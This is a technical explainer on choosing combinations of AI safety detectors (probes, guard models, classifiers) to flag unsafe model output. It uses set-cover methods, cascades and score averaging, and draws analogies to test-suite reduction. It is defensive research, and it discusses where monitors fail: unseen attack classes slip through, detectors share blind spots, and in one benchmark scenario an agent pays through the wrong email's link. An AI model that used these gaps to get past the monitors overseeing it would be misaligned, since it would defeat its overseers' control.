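| Medical questions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| News reports | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Security advice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Crime fiction | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding a detector can't reduce the number of harmless kinds flagged, so it is enough to compare the four irreducible covering sets:

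| Covering set | Sum of the detectors' false alarms | Harmless kinds flagged |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 3 | 3 |
| {A, C, D} | 6 | 4 |
| {B, C, E} | 4 | 3 |
| {C, D, E} | 5 | 2 |

The best set is {C, D, E}, because its members make the same mistakes. Both simpler approaches would choose {A, B}, which has the fewest detectors and the lowest sum.

The greedy method also goes wrong here. Suppose that at each step it picks the detector that flags the fewest new kinds of harmless output per newly covered class. It starts with B, which flags one kind and covers three classes. It then picks A, which flags two new kinds for the three remaining classes, a better ratio than C, D or E. The result is {A, B}. But D adds no new false alarms once C is in the set, which this rule doesn't take into account. In weighted set cover each detector has a fixed weight, but in red-blue set cover the number of false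 alarms a detector adds depends on the other detectors in the set.

### How much harder is it to approximate?

For ordinary set cover, greedy's guaranteed factor grows with the logarithm of the number of classes. The known guarantees for red-blue set cover grow with a power of the number of detectors, m. Chlamtáč, Makarychev and Vakilian (2023), in *Approximating Red-Blue Set Cover and Minimum Monotone Satisfying Assignment*, trace the earlier results. Carr and co-authors achieved a factor of 2√m when each set contains only one blue element. In 2007, Michael Elkin and David Peleg came close to this for the general case, with 2√(m log(n + k)) for n red and k blue elements. Chlamtáč and colleagues reduced the factor to a constant times

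m^(1/3) · (log n)^(4/3) · log k.

Their method exploits the kind of overlap that the greedy algorithm missed. If each detector in the best set flags many harmless texts but the set as a whole flags few, many of its detectors must flag the same harmless text. For each harmless text, the method considers only the detectors that flag it and uses a linear programming relaxation to choose among them. In the example, the detectors that flag crime fiction are C, D and E, which make up the best set.

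The approximation factor probably cannot be improved much. Carr and co-authors observe that a theorem by Irit Dinur and Shmuel Safra rules out any factor that is a fixed power of log m, unless P = NP. This holds even if every detector fires on one class and flags two harmless texts. Chlamtáč and colleagues show that a factor much below m^(1/4) cannot be achieved efficiently if the hypergraph Dense-vs-Random conjecture holds. The conjecture implies that it is hard to choose a given number of sets whose union is nearly as small as possible, and Chlamtáč and colleagues reduce that problem to red-blue set cover.

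These factors are too large to be useful for a real pool. With 3,520 probes, 44 classes and 10,000 harmless texts, m^(1/3) is about 15, but the logarithms multiply it by about 170. The simple argument about sums gives a tighter bound. An irreducible covering set for 44 classes has at most 44 detectors, so weighted greedy produces at most about 190 (44 · H(44)) times the minimum number of false alarms. The bound is much lower if the best set is small.

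For a pool of 19 guard models, the developer can still find the exact answer by trying every subset. If the harmless collection has 10,000 texts, a program can store each detector's flags on it in 157 64-bit words. The search then needs about 82 million more operations, which take less than a second on a laptop. Most of the effort goes into collecting harmless texts that resemble the service's real traffic.

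### Combining scores instead of flags

So far, each detector's output has been a yes or a no, and one yes has been enough to flag a text. Chlamtáč and colleagues point out that choosing detectors for such a rule is the known learning-theory problem of learning a disjunction (a rule of the form "A or B or C") from labelled examples. A developer with access to the detectors' scores can use other rules.

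*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on defending models against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), averages the logits of a probe and a separate classifier. The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Here is an invented example with three texts, where the last column turns the average logit back into a probability:

| Text | Probe | Classifier | Combined |
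|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Harmless | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Harmless | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

A threshold of 0.4 on the combined score flags only the unsafe text. Separate thresholds on the probe and the classifier can't do this if a flag from either one is enough. To catch the unsafe text, at least one of them needs a threshold below 0.45, and it then also flags the harmless text that it scores at 0.60.

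Averaging two detectors helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, combining two classifiers of different sizes gave a modest improvement, and combining a probe with a classifier gave a larger one. The probe was trained on the same kind of data as the classifiers, but the correlations between their predictions suggest that it picks up on different signals. When one flag is enough, a developer instead wants the detectors to make the same false alarms, because the false alarms then do the least damage.

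### Running the cheap detector first

The classifier doesn't have to run on everything. In the staged version in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the probe runs throughout the answer, and the classifier runs only when the probe's score passes a threshold. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, gives Anthropic's figures for a similar system, in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes what it flags to a combined probe and classifier. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation needed for Claude Opus 4.0's traffic. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. With ten million harmless queries a day, that rate would mean 5,000 refusals a day, while five independent detectors that each flag 1% of harmless queries would together flag about 490,000. A low refusal rate isn't enough by itself, since a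 system that never flags anything has a rate of zero.

In another example, Kramár and colleagues use a probe to classify the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the rest. When the probe sent 8% of prompts to Flash, this chain had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Even a chain that cost about a fiftieth as much to run as Flash was more accurate than Flash. These results cover prompts about cyberattacks, not model outputs.

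Requiring both stages to flag a text, instead of just one, reduces false alarms. If the stages' errors are independent, their recalls multiply and so do their false alarm rates. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools that look for security flaws, works through a case where 5% of the items are real problems. The first stage has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 30%, so only 14% of its flags are right. Adding a second stage with a recall of 85% and a false alarm rate of 10% raises this to 57%. The combined false alarm rate is 3%, but recall falls to 76.5%.

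The benefit shrinks if the second stage tends to repeat the first one's mistakes, and disappears if it repeats them all. *Agentic Security* warns that two prompts to the same model are "one detector with extra latency". It therefore recommends a second stage that differs in some important way, such as a model from another provider or a check based on fixed rules.

The second stage also can't catch attacks that the first stage doesn't pass on. In *Escalate or Close*, Jev alone caught 99% of path traversal attacks, which are web requests that try to reach files outside the permitted folder. None of the trained detectors had seen this kind of attack in training. When a cheaper first stage passed only the most suspicious 20% of traffic to Jev, the chain caught 19% of the attacks with a model based on short character or word sequences, 79% with the small language model ModernBERT, and 97% with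 a set of fixed rules. Even with the fixed rules, the chain caught only 29% of recent attacks that bypass a login, because the rules gave most of these a score of zero.

A developer can avoid this loss by passing the texts that the first stage does not flag to the second, and flagging any text that either stage flags. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports results for such a chain on requests that combine pictures and text. Recall rose from 88.0% to 92.3%, and the false alarm rate rose from 2.6% to 4.3%. The second stage read 58% of the test requests. On a live service, where nearly all requests are harmless, it would have to read almost everything, so there would be little saving.

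### Why these are no longer hitting set problems

In hitting set, adding a detector never uncovers a class that another detector already covers. If the detectors' scores are averaged, it can. If B gives a fraud message 0.60 and A gives it 0.10, B alone flags it at a threshold of 0.5, but their average of 0.35 doesn't. A chain that requires two flags has the same problem. Two stages that each catch 85% of a class both get a 1 in the firing table if the minimum recall is 80%, but if their errors are independent, the chain catches only 72% and gets a 0. The chain's entry can't be worked out from the stages' entries, because the table doesn't record which examples each detector missed.

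The first stage of such a chain has to pass on enough of every class. If it consists of several probes, any of which can send a text to the second stage, choosing them is still a covering problem. Their false alarms now use computing time instead of causing refusals, so their thresholds can be lower. For example, five independent probes, each with a 1% false alarm rate, would send 4.9% of harmless texts to the second stage. If that stage flags a tenth of them, the system's false alarm rate is about 0.5%.

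The developer can also treat each combination as a single detector with its own column in the firing table. A pool of 19 guard models gives 342 two-stage chains, counting both orders, and many more with different thresholds. If the developer has stored every model's score for every test text, including the harmless ones, they can fill in these columns without running the models again.

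## Does a smallest set still work when new classes of unsafe output appear?

When a developer adds a new class to the catalogue, one extra detector is enough to restore coverage, as long as some detector in the pool fires on that class. Until the class is catalogued, the chosen detectors may miss it. The whole pool is at least as likely to catch it as any smaller set. In experiments on the same problem in software testing, the loss from using small sets ranged from almost nothing to more than half of the faults.

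### Updating the set

Suppose the smallest covering set has k detectors and the catalogue gains one class. The new minimum is either k or k + 1. It can't be less than k, because a set that covers the longer catalogue also covers the old one. It can't be more than k + 1, because the developer can keep the old set and add any detector that fires on the new class.

The patched set may be larger than necessary. In the earlier table, any two of the detectors P, Q and R cover all three classes. Suppose the developer runs P and Q, and only R fires on a new fourth class. Adding R gives three detectors, although P and R alone would cover all four classes. If 25 new classes appear one at a time and the developer adds a specialized detector for each, the set grows by 25, even if one broad detector would have flagged them all.

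Jansen, Mömke and Schumacher (2025), in *Hardness of SetCover Reoptimization*, study how much an old smallest set helps in finding a new one. When one class is added, a known method finds a set whose size is within any chosen fraction ε of the minimum in polynomial time. If the old set has at least 1/ε detectors, the method adds one that flags the new class, because one extra detector is then a small enough error. Otherwise it tries every set of the same size as the old one. For an error of 10%, this can mean trying every set of nine detectors, and a pool of 200 has about a million billion such sets.

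Jansen and colleagues prove that the exponent must grow as ε shrinks, unless FPT = W[2]. If some method avoided this, we could start with a catalogue so simple that its smallest set is obvious and add the real classes one by one. At each step, we would run the method with ε small enough that the error is less than one detector, and therefore zero. After adding the last class, we would have a smallest set for the whole table, in a running time that would put set cover in FPT. So the old set narrows the new minimum to two values, but deciding between them can still be hard.

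If detectors differ in cost, the patched set costs at most twice the minimum. Its cost is that of the cheapest old set plus that of the cheapest detector for the new class. Any set that covers the longer catalogue costs at least as much as either of these, because it must cover every old class and contain a detector for the new one. Jansen and colleagues show that guaranteeing a factor below 1.5 is NP-hard.

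An old smallest set is much less useful when the pool changes. To see why, take any table and add a detector that fires on every class. That detector alone is the smallest set, which takes no work to find. If the developer then has to withdraw it, they face the original table and know nothing useful about it. The results for all four kinds of change are:

| Change | Fewest detectors | Lowest total cost |
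|---|---|---|
| Add a class | within any fraction ε, but slow for small ε | factor 2 possible, below 1.5 NP-hard |
| Remove a class | within any fraction ε, but slow for small ε | as hard as starting afresh |
| Add a detector | any factor below half of ln n is NP-hard | as hard as starting afresh |
| Withdraw a detector | as hard as starting afresh | as hard as starting afresh |

With 19 guard models, none of this matters, because the developer can search again from scratch in well under a second. Most of the work is measuring the new row, which takes dozens of unsafe examples of the new class. It makes sense to test the detectors already in use first, as in lazy constraint generation, and to run the rest of the pool only if none of them flags the new class.

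### Hiding a known class from the search

A class that nobody has catalogued has no row in the firing table, so the search can't take it into account. Suppose five of 19 detectors would fire on it, and the developer's choice has nothing to do with which five. A set of two then misses the class with probability

(14/19) · (13/18) ≈ 0.53.

For a set of five, the probability is 17%. A real search may do better, because it favours detectors that fire on many known classes, and these are probably more likely to fire on a new one.

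We can simulate an unknown class by hiding a known one. If we hide fraud in the six-class example, the smallest sets that cover the other five classes are {A, B}, {A, C} and {C, E}. Only {A, B} catches fraud. The greedy method never finds {A, B}, because it starts with C and then adds A or E to catch self-harm.

The same test gives a better outcome on the POLY-GUARD results at a minimum recall of 55%. The smallest set catches the hidden domain in ten cases out of 12, while the whole pool catches it every time. If we hide any domain other than law or code, the developer still chooses Aegis Defensive and a second model for law, and Aegis Defensive catches the hidden domain. If we hide law, Aegis Defensive covers the other 11 domains alone, but its recall on law is only 36%. If we hide code, a single model such as Granite Guardian 3B or WildGuard covers the rest, but no such model reaches 55%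 on code, although Granite Guardian 3B only just misses it.

A developer can run this test on any firing table, with one search per class. But it probably makes detectors look better than they are. Hiding a row from the search doesn't remove that class from the detectors' training data, and the 12 domains also share a benchmark and a way of writing examples. Probes take little compute to train, so the developer can also leave the hidden class out of their training data.

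The path traversal results in *Escalate or Close* showed that detectors can differ greatly on a kind of attack they have never seen. Comparing the same detectors on familiar attacks might not have revealed so large a gap.

### What happened when programmers ran fewer tests

Programmers keep a suite of tests that they run after each change to a program. Yoo and Harman (2010) explain in *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation* that suites tend to grow with the software until running every test takes too many resources. One remedy is to find the fewest tests that still run every line of code the full suite runs. This is set cover, with tests in place of detectors and lines in place of classes. The tests are meant to catch faults, but nobody choosing them has a list of future faults, which correspond to the unknown classes of unsafe output.

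In the 1990s, Wong, Horgan and colleagues studied how shrinking a test suite while keeping its coverage the same affects fault detection, in *Effect of Test Set Minimization on Fault Detection Effectiveness*. They measured coverage in two ways. Block coverage counts the blocks of code that the tests run, where a block is a stretch of instructions that always run together. All-uses coverage checks whether the tests carry each value from where the program sets it to where the program uses it. In a study of randomly selected test sets, Wong and co-authors (1998) found little or no loss of fault detection at constant coverage. They concluded that coverage matters more than the number of tests.

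Rothermel, Harrold and colleagues (1998) came to the opposite conclusion in *An Empirical Study of the Effects of Minimization on the Fault Detection*. They reduced test suites of various sizes for several programs and reported that this can severely compromise fault detection. In many cases the smaller suite missed more than half of the faults that the full suite caught, and in some it missed all of them.

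Zhang, Marinov and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of JUnit Test-Suite Reduction*, suggest some reasons for the disagreement. The programs that Rothermel and colleagues used had only 138 to 516 lines, but hundreds or thousands of tests, most of which a computer had generated. A few tests can run every line of such a short program, so the search discards nearly all the others, including tests whose particular inputs would have exposed a fault. A developer who picks a few probes from a pool of thousands to cover a short catalogue is in a similar position. (The two groups also used different faults, which could explain part of the difference.)

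Zhang and colleagues themselves studied 19 versions of four Java programs, using the tests that the programmers had written over the years. They measured the losses on mutants, which are copies of a program with one small automatic change, and on faults that people had inserted by hand. The averages below are for choosing individual tests:

| The smaller suite must still run | Search | Tests removed | Mutants missed | Inserted faults missed |
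|---|---|---|---|---|
| every statement | greedy | 44.8% | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| every statement | exact | 45.3% | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| every function | greedy | 65.1% | 5.2% | 11.8% |
| every function | exact | 65.5% | 5.1% | 12.8% |

The choice of requirement mattered much more than the choice of search, which made almost no difference to the size of the suite or to what it missed. Suites that only had to run every function missed more than twice as many faults as suites that had to run every statement. A function contains many statements, much as a broad class contains many narrow ones, so this suggests that splitting broad classes helps against unknown classes as well as known ones. However, the suites that had to run every statement also kept more tests, which may account for some of their advantage.

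### Do good results at the start predict later ones?

These experiments used artificial faults, but Shi, Gyori and colleagues (2018) used real ones in *Evaluating Test-Suite Reduction in Real Software Evolution*. They collected 1,478 cases where a change to one of 32 Java projects had made some tests fail. For each project, they reduced the test suites of earlier versions that had passed every test, then checked which of the later failures the smaller suites would have caught. They assumed that the programmers would keep any tests written after the reduction.

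The reduced suites kept 52% of the tests on average and missed only 2.7% of mutants at the time of the reduction. They did much worse later. With the greedy method, 26% of the later failures would have gone unnoticed, because the reduction had removed every test that failed. In 52%, it had removed at least one of them, so the programmers might have overlooked a fault if the tests failed for different reasons. (Both figures leave out occasions when only new tests failed.)

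Removing half of the tests at random would hide about half of the failures that show up in only one test, and about a quarter of those that show up in two. Covering the same lines may therefore have helped little more than keeping a random half of the tests.

A suite's loss on mutants poorly predicted how many later failures it would miss. Shi and colleagues also tried using the suite's record on earlier failures, which worked better but still not well. A developer who tests a covering set on fresh examples of the known classes faces a similar problem, because the results may not carry over to a new class.

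A stricter requirement helped here too. When the smaller suite had to catch every mutant that the full suite caught, it kept 61% of the tests, and the share of later failures it would have missed fell to 10–13%, depending on the search method.

If the programmers had known which tests would fail later, they could have kept only those, about 20% of the total on average, and caught every failure. But they had no way to identify those tests in advance.

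Tests and detectors are only roughly comparable. A program's future faults lie in code that the programmers can read, but a new class of unsafe output may have little in common with anything in the catalogue. However, while a test checks only what its writer thought of, a guard model has learned from many examples and may recognise a harm that nobody listed.

### Rules that cover a benchmark but miss new cases

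In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment to find out how much unsafe behaviour existing benchmarks fail to test for in AI agents that use tools such as email and payment services. For each test case in a benchmark, they had a language model write a rule that would prevent the unsafe action. They then used the greedy method for set cover to choose a small set of rules, removed rules that repeated others, and checked that the remaining rules prevented every unsafe action in the benchmark.

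Next, a language model generated 500 new scenarios from the same tools. In one, a user asks the agent to answer an email about an invoice and pay using the link in that email. The agent answers the right email but takes the payment link from a different, forwarded one. Chen and colleagues added the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and dropped a scenario as soon as the agent handled it safely. The uncovered rate is the share of scenarios left at the end.

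Across 12 environments and three older models, the rate ranged from 5.6% to 78%. Five stronger models generally did better but still left gaps. In five environments from one benchmark, the rates were between 6.6% and 13.4% for GPT-5 and between 28% and 46% for Qwen3-32B. The lowest rates are hard to interpret because the model that judged whether an action was safe is right only 91.5% of the time. For the higher rates, a second judge gave broadly similar results.

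In most environments, more than half of the remaining unsafe cases were of a kind that the benchmark didn't contain. The others were familiar kinds in new circumstances, which the rules should have prevented. Detectors chosen from the same benchmark might do better or worse than the rules, because an agent can ignore a rule in its instructions, while a detector works separately from the agent. The experiment also measures the gaps in the whole benchmark, so we can't tell how many of them came from choosing only a few rules.

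It would help to know how complete a catalogue is, but there is no standard way to measure this. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how widely a set of test prompts activates safety-related directions in a model's internal activations. But those directions are found from a sample of known harmful prompts, so the method could miss a kind of harm unlike any in the sample.

### Requiring two detectors for each class

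The usual protection against surprises is to require several detectors for each class. In the general problem, called set multicover, each class i needs at least bᵢ detectors. The integer program stays the same except that bᵢ replaces the 1 on the right of each condition. The greedy method picks the detector that fires on the most classes still short of their required number. If we score a set by counting its detectors for each class, up to the number required, the score has diminishing returns. Wolsey's theorem therefore applies, and the greedy set is at most 1 + ln s times as large as the smallest, where s is the most classes that any detector fires on, however large the bᵢ are.

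Covering each class twice takes at least one more detector than covering it once, because removing any detector from a double covering set leaves a covering set. The increase can be much larger. The six-class example goes from two detectors to all five, and a pool with one generalist and 44 specialists goes from one detector to 45. If the pool has two generalists, those two are enough. In the POLY-GUARD table at a minimum of 50%, any two of Granite Guardian 3B, Granite Guardian 5B and WildGuard cover all 12 domains twice. At 55%, only Aegis Defensive fires on code, so no double covering set exists.

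How much the second detector helps with an unknown class depends on whether the two tend to miss the same things. Suppose each has a 20% chance of missing a new class. If their misses are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to

0.2² + 0.5 · 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.12,

or 12%. If they always miss the same classes, it is 20%, and the second detector adds nothing.

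In the POLY-GUARD results, WildGuard and both versions of Granite Guardian each reach at least 50% on all 12 domains, but all three fall below 50% on insecure code, which the benchmark counts as part of the code domain. A developer whose catalogue had one row for code would see three detectors listed there, even though none of them reliably catches insecure code.

Detectors from the same family are especially likely to fail together, as both versions of Granite Guardian did when the finance and law texts were conversations instead of requests.

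The developer can therefore require two different kinds of detector for each class, such as a probe and a guard model. This is still an ordinary set cover problem. We replace each row of the firing table with two, one that keeps only the probes' 1s and one that keeps only the guard models' 1s, and every earlier method works on the longer table. In the six-class example, if A and B are guard models and the others are probes, this again takes all five detectors, so requiring both kinds doesn't add any. A probe and a guard model trained on the same examples may still miss the same outputs, and every additional detector adds false alarms.

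The developer can still run the detectors left out of the set on a random 1% of outputs, without blocking anything, and have people review any output that these detectors flag but the chosen set doesn't. If a reviewed output turns out to be unsafe, it reveals either a weakness on a known class or a new class to add to the catalogue. To find a class that every detector in the pool misses, the developer has to rely on users' reports or a deliberate search for new failures, like the one by Chen and colleagues.
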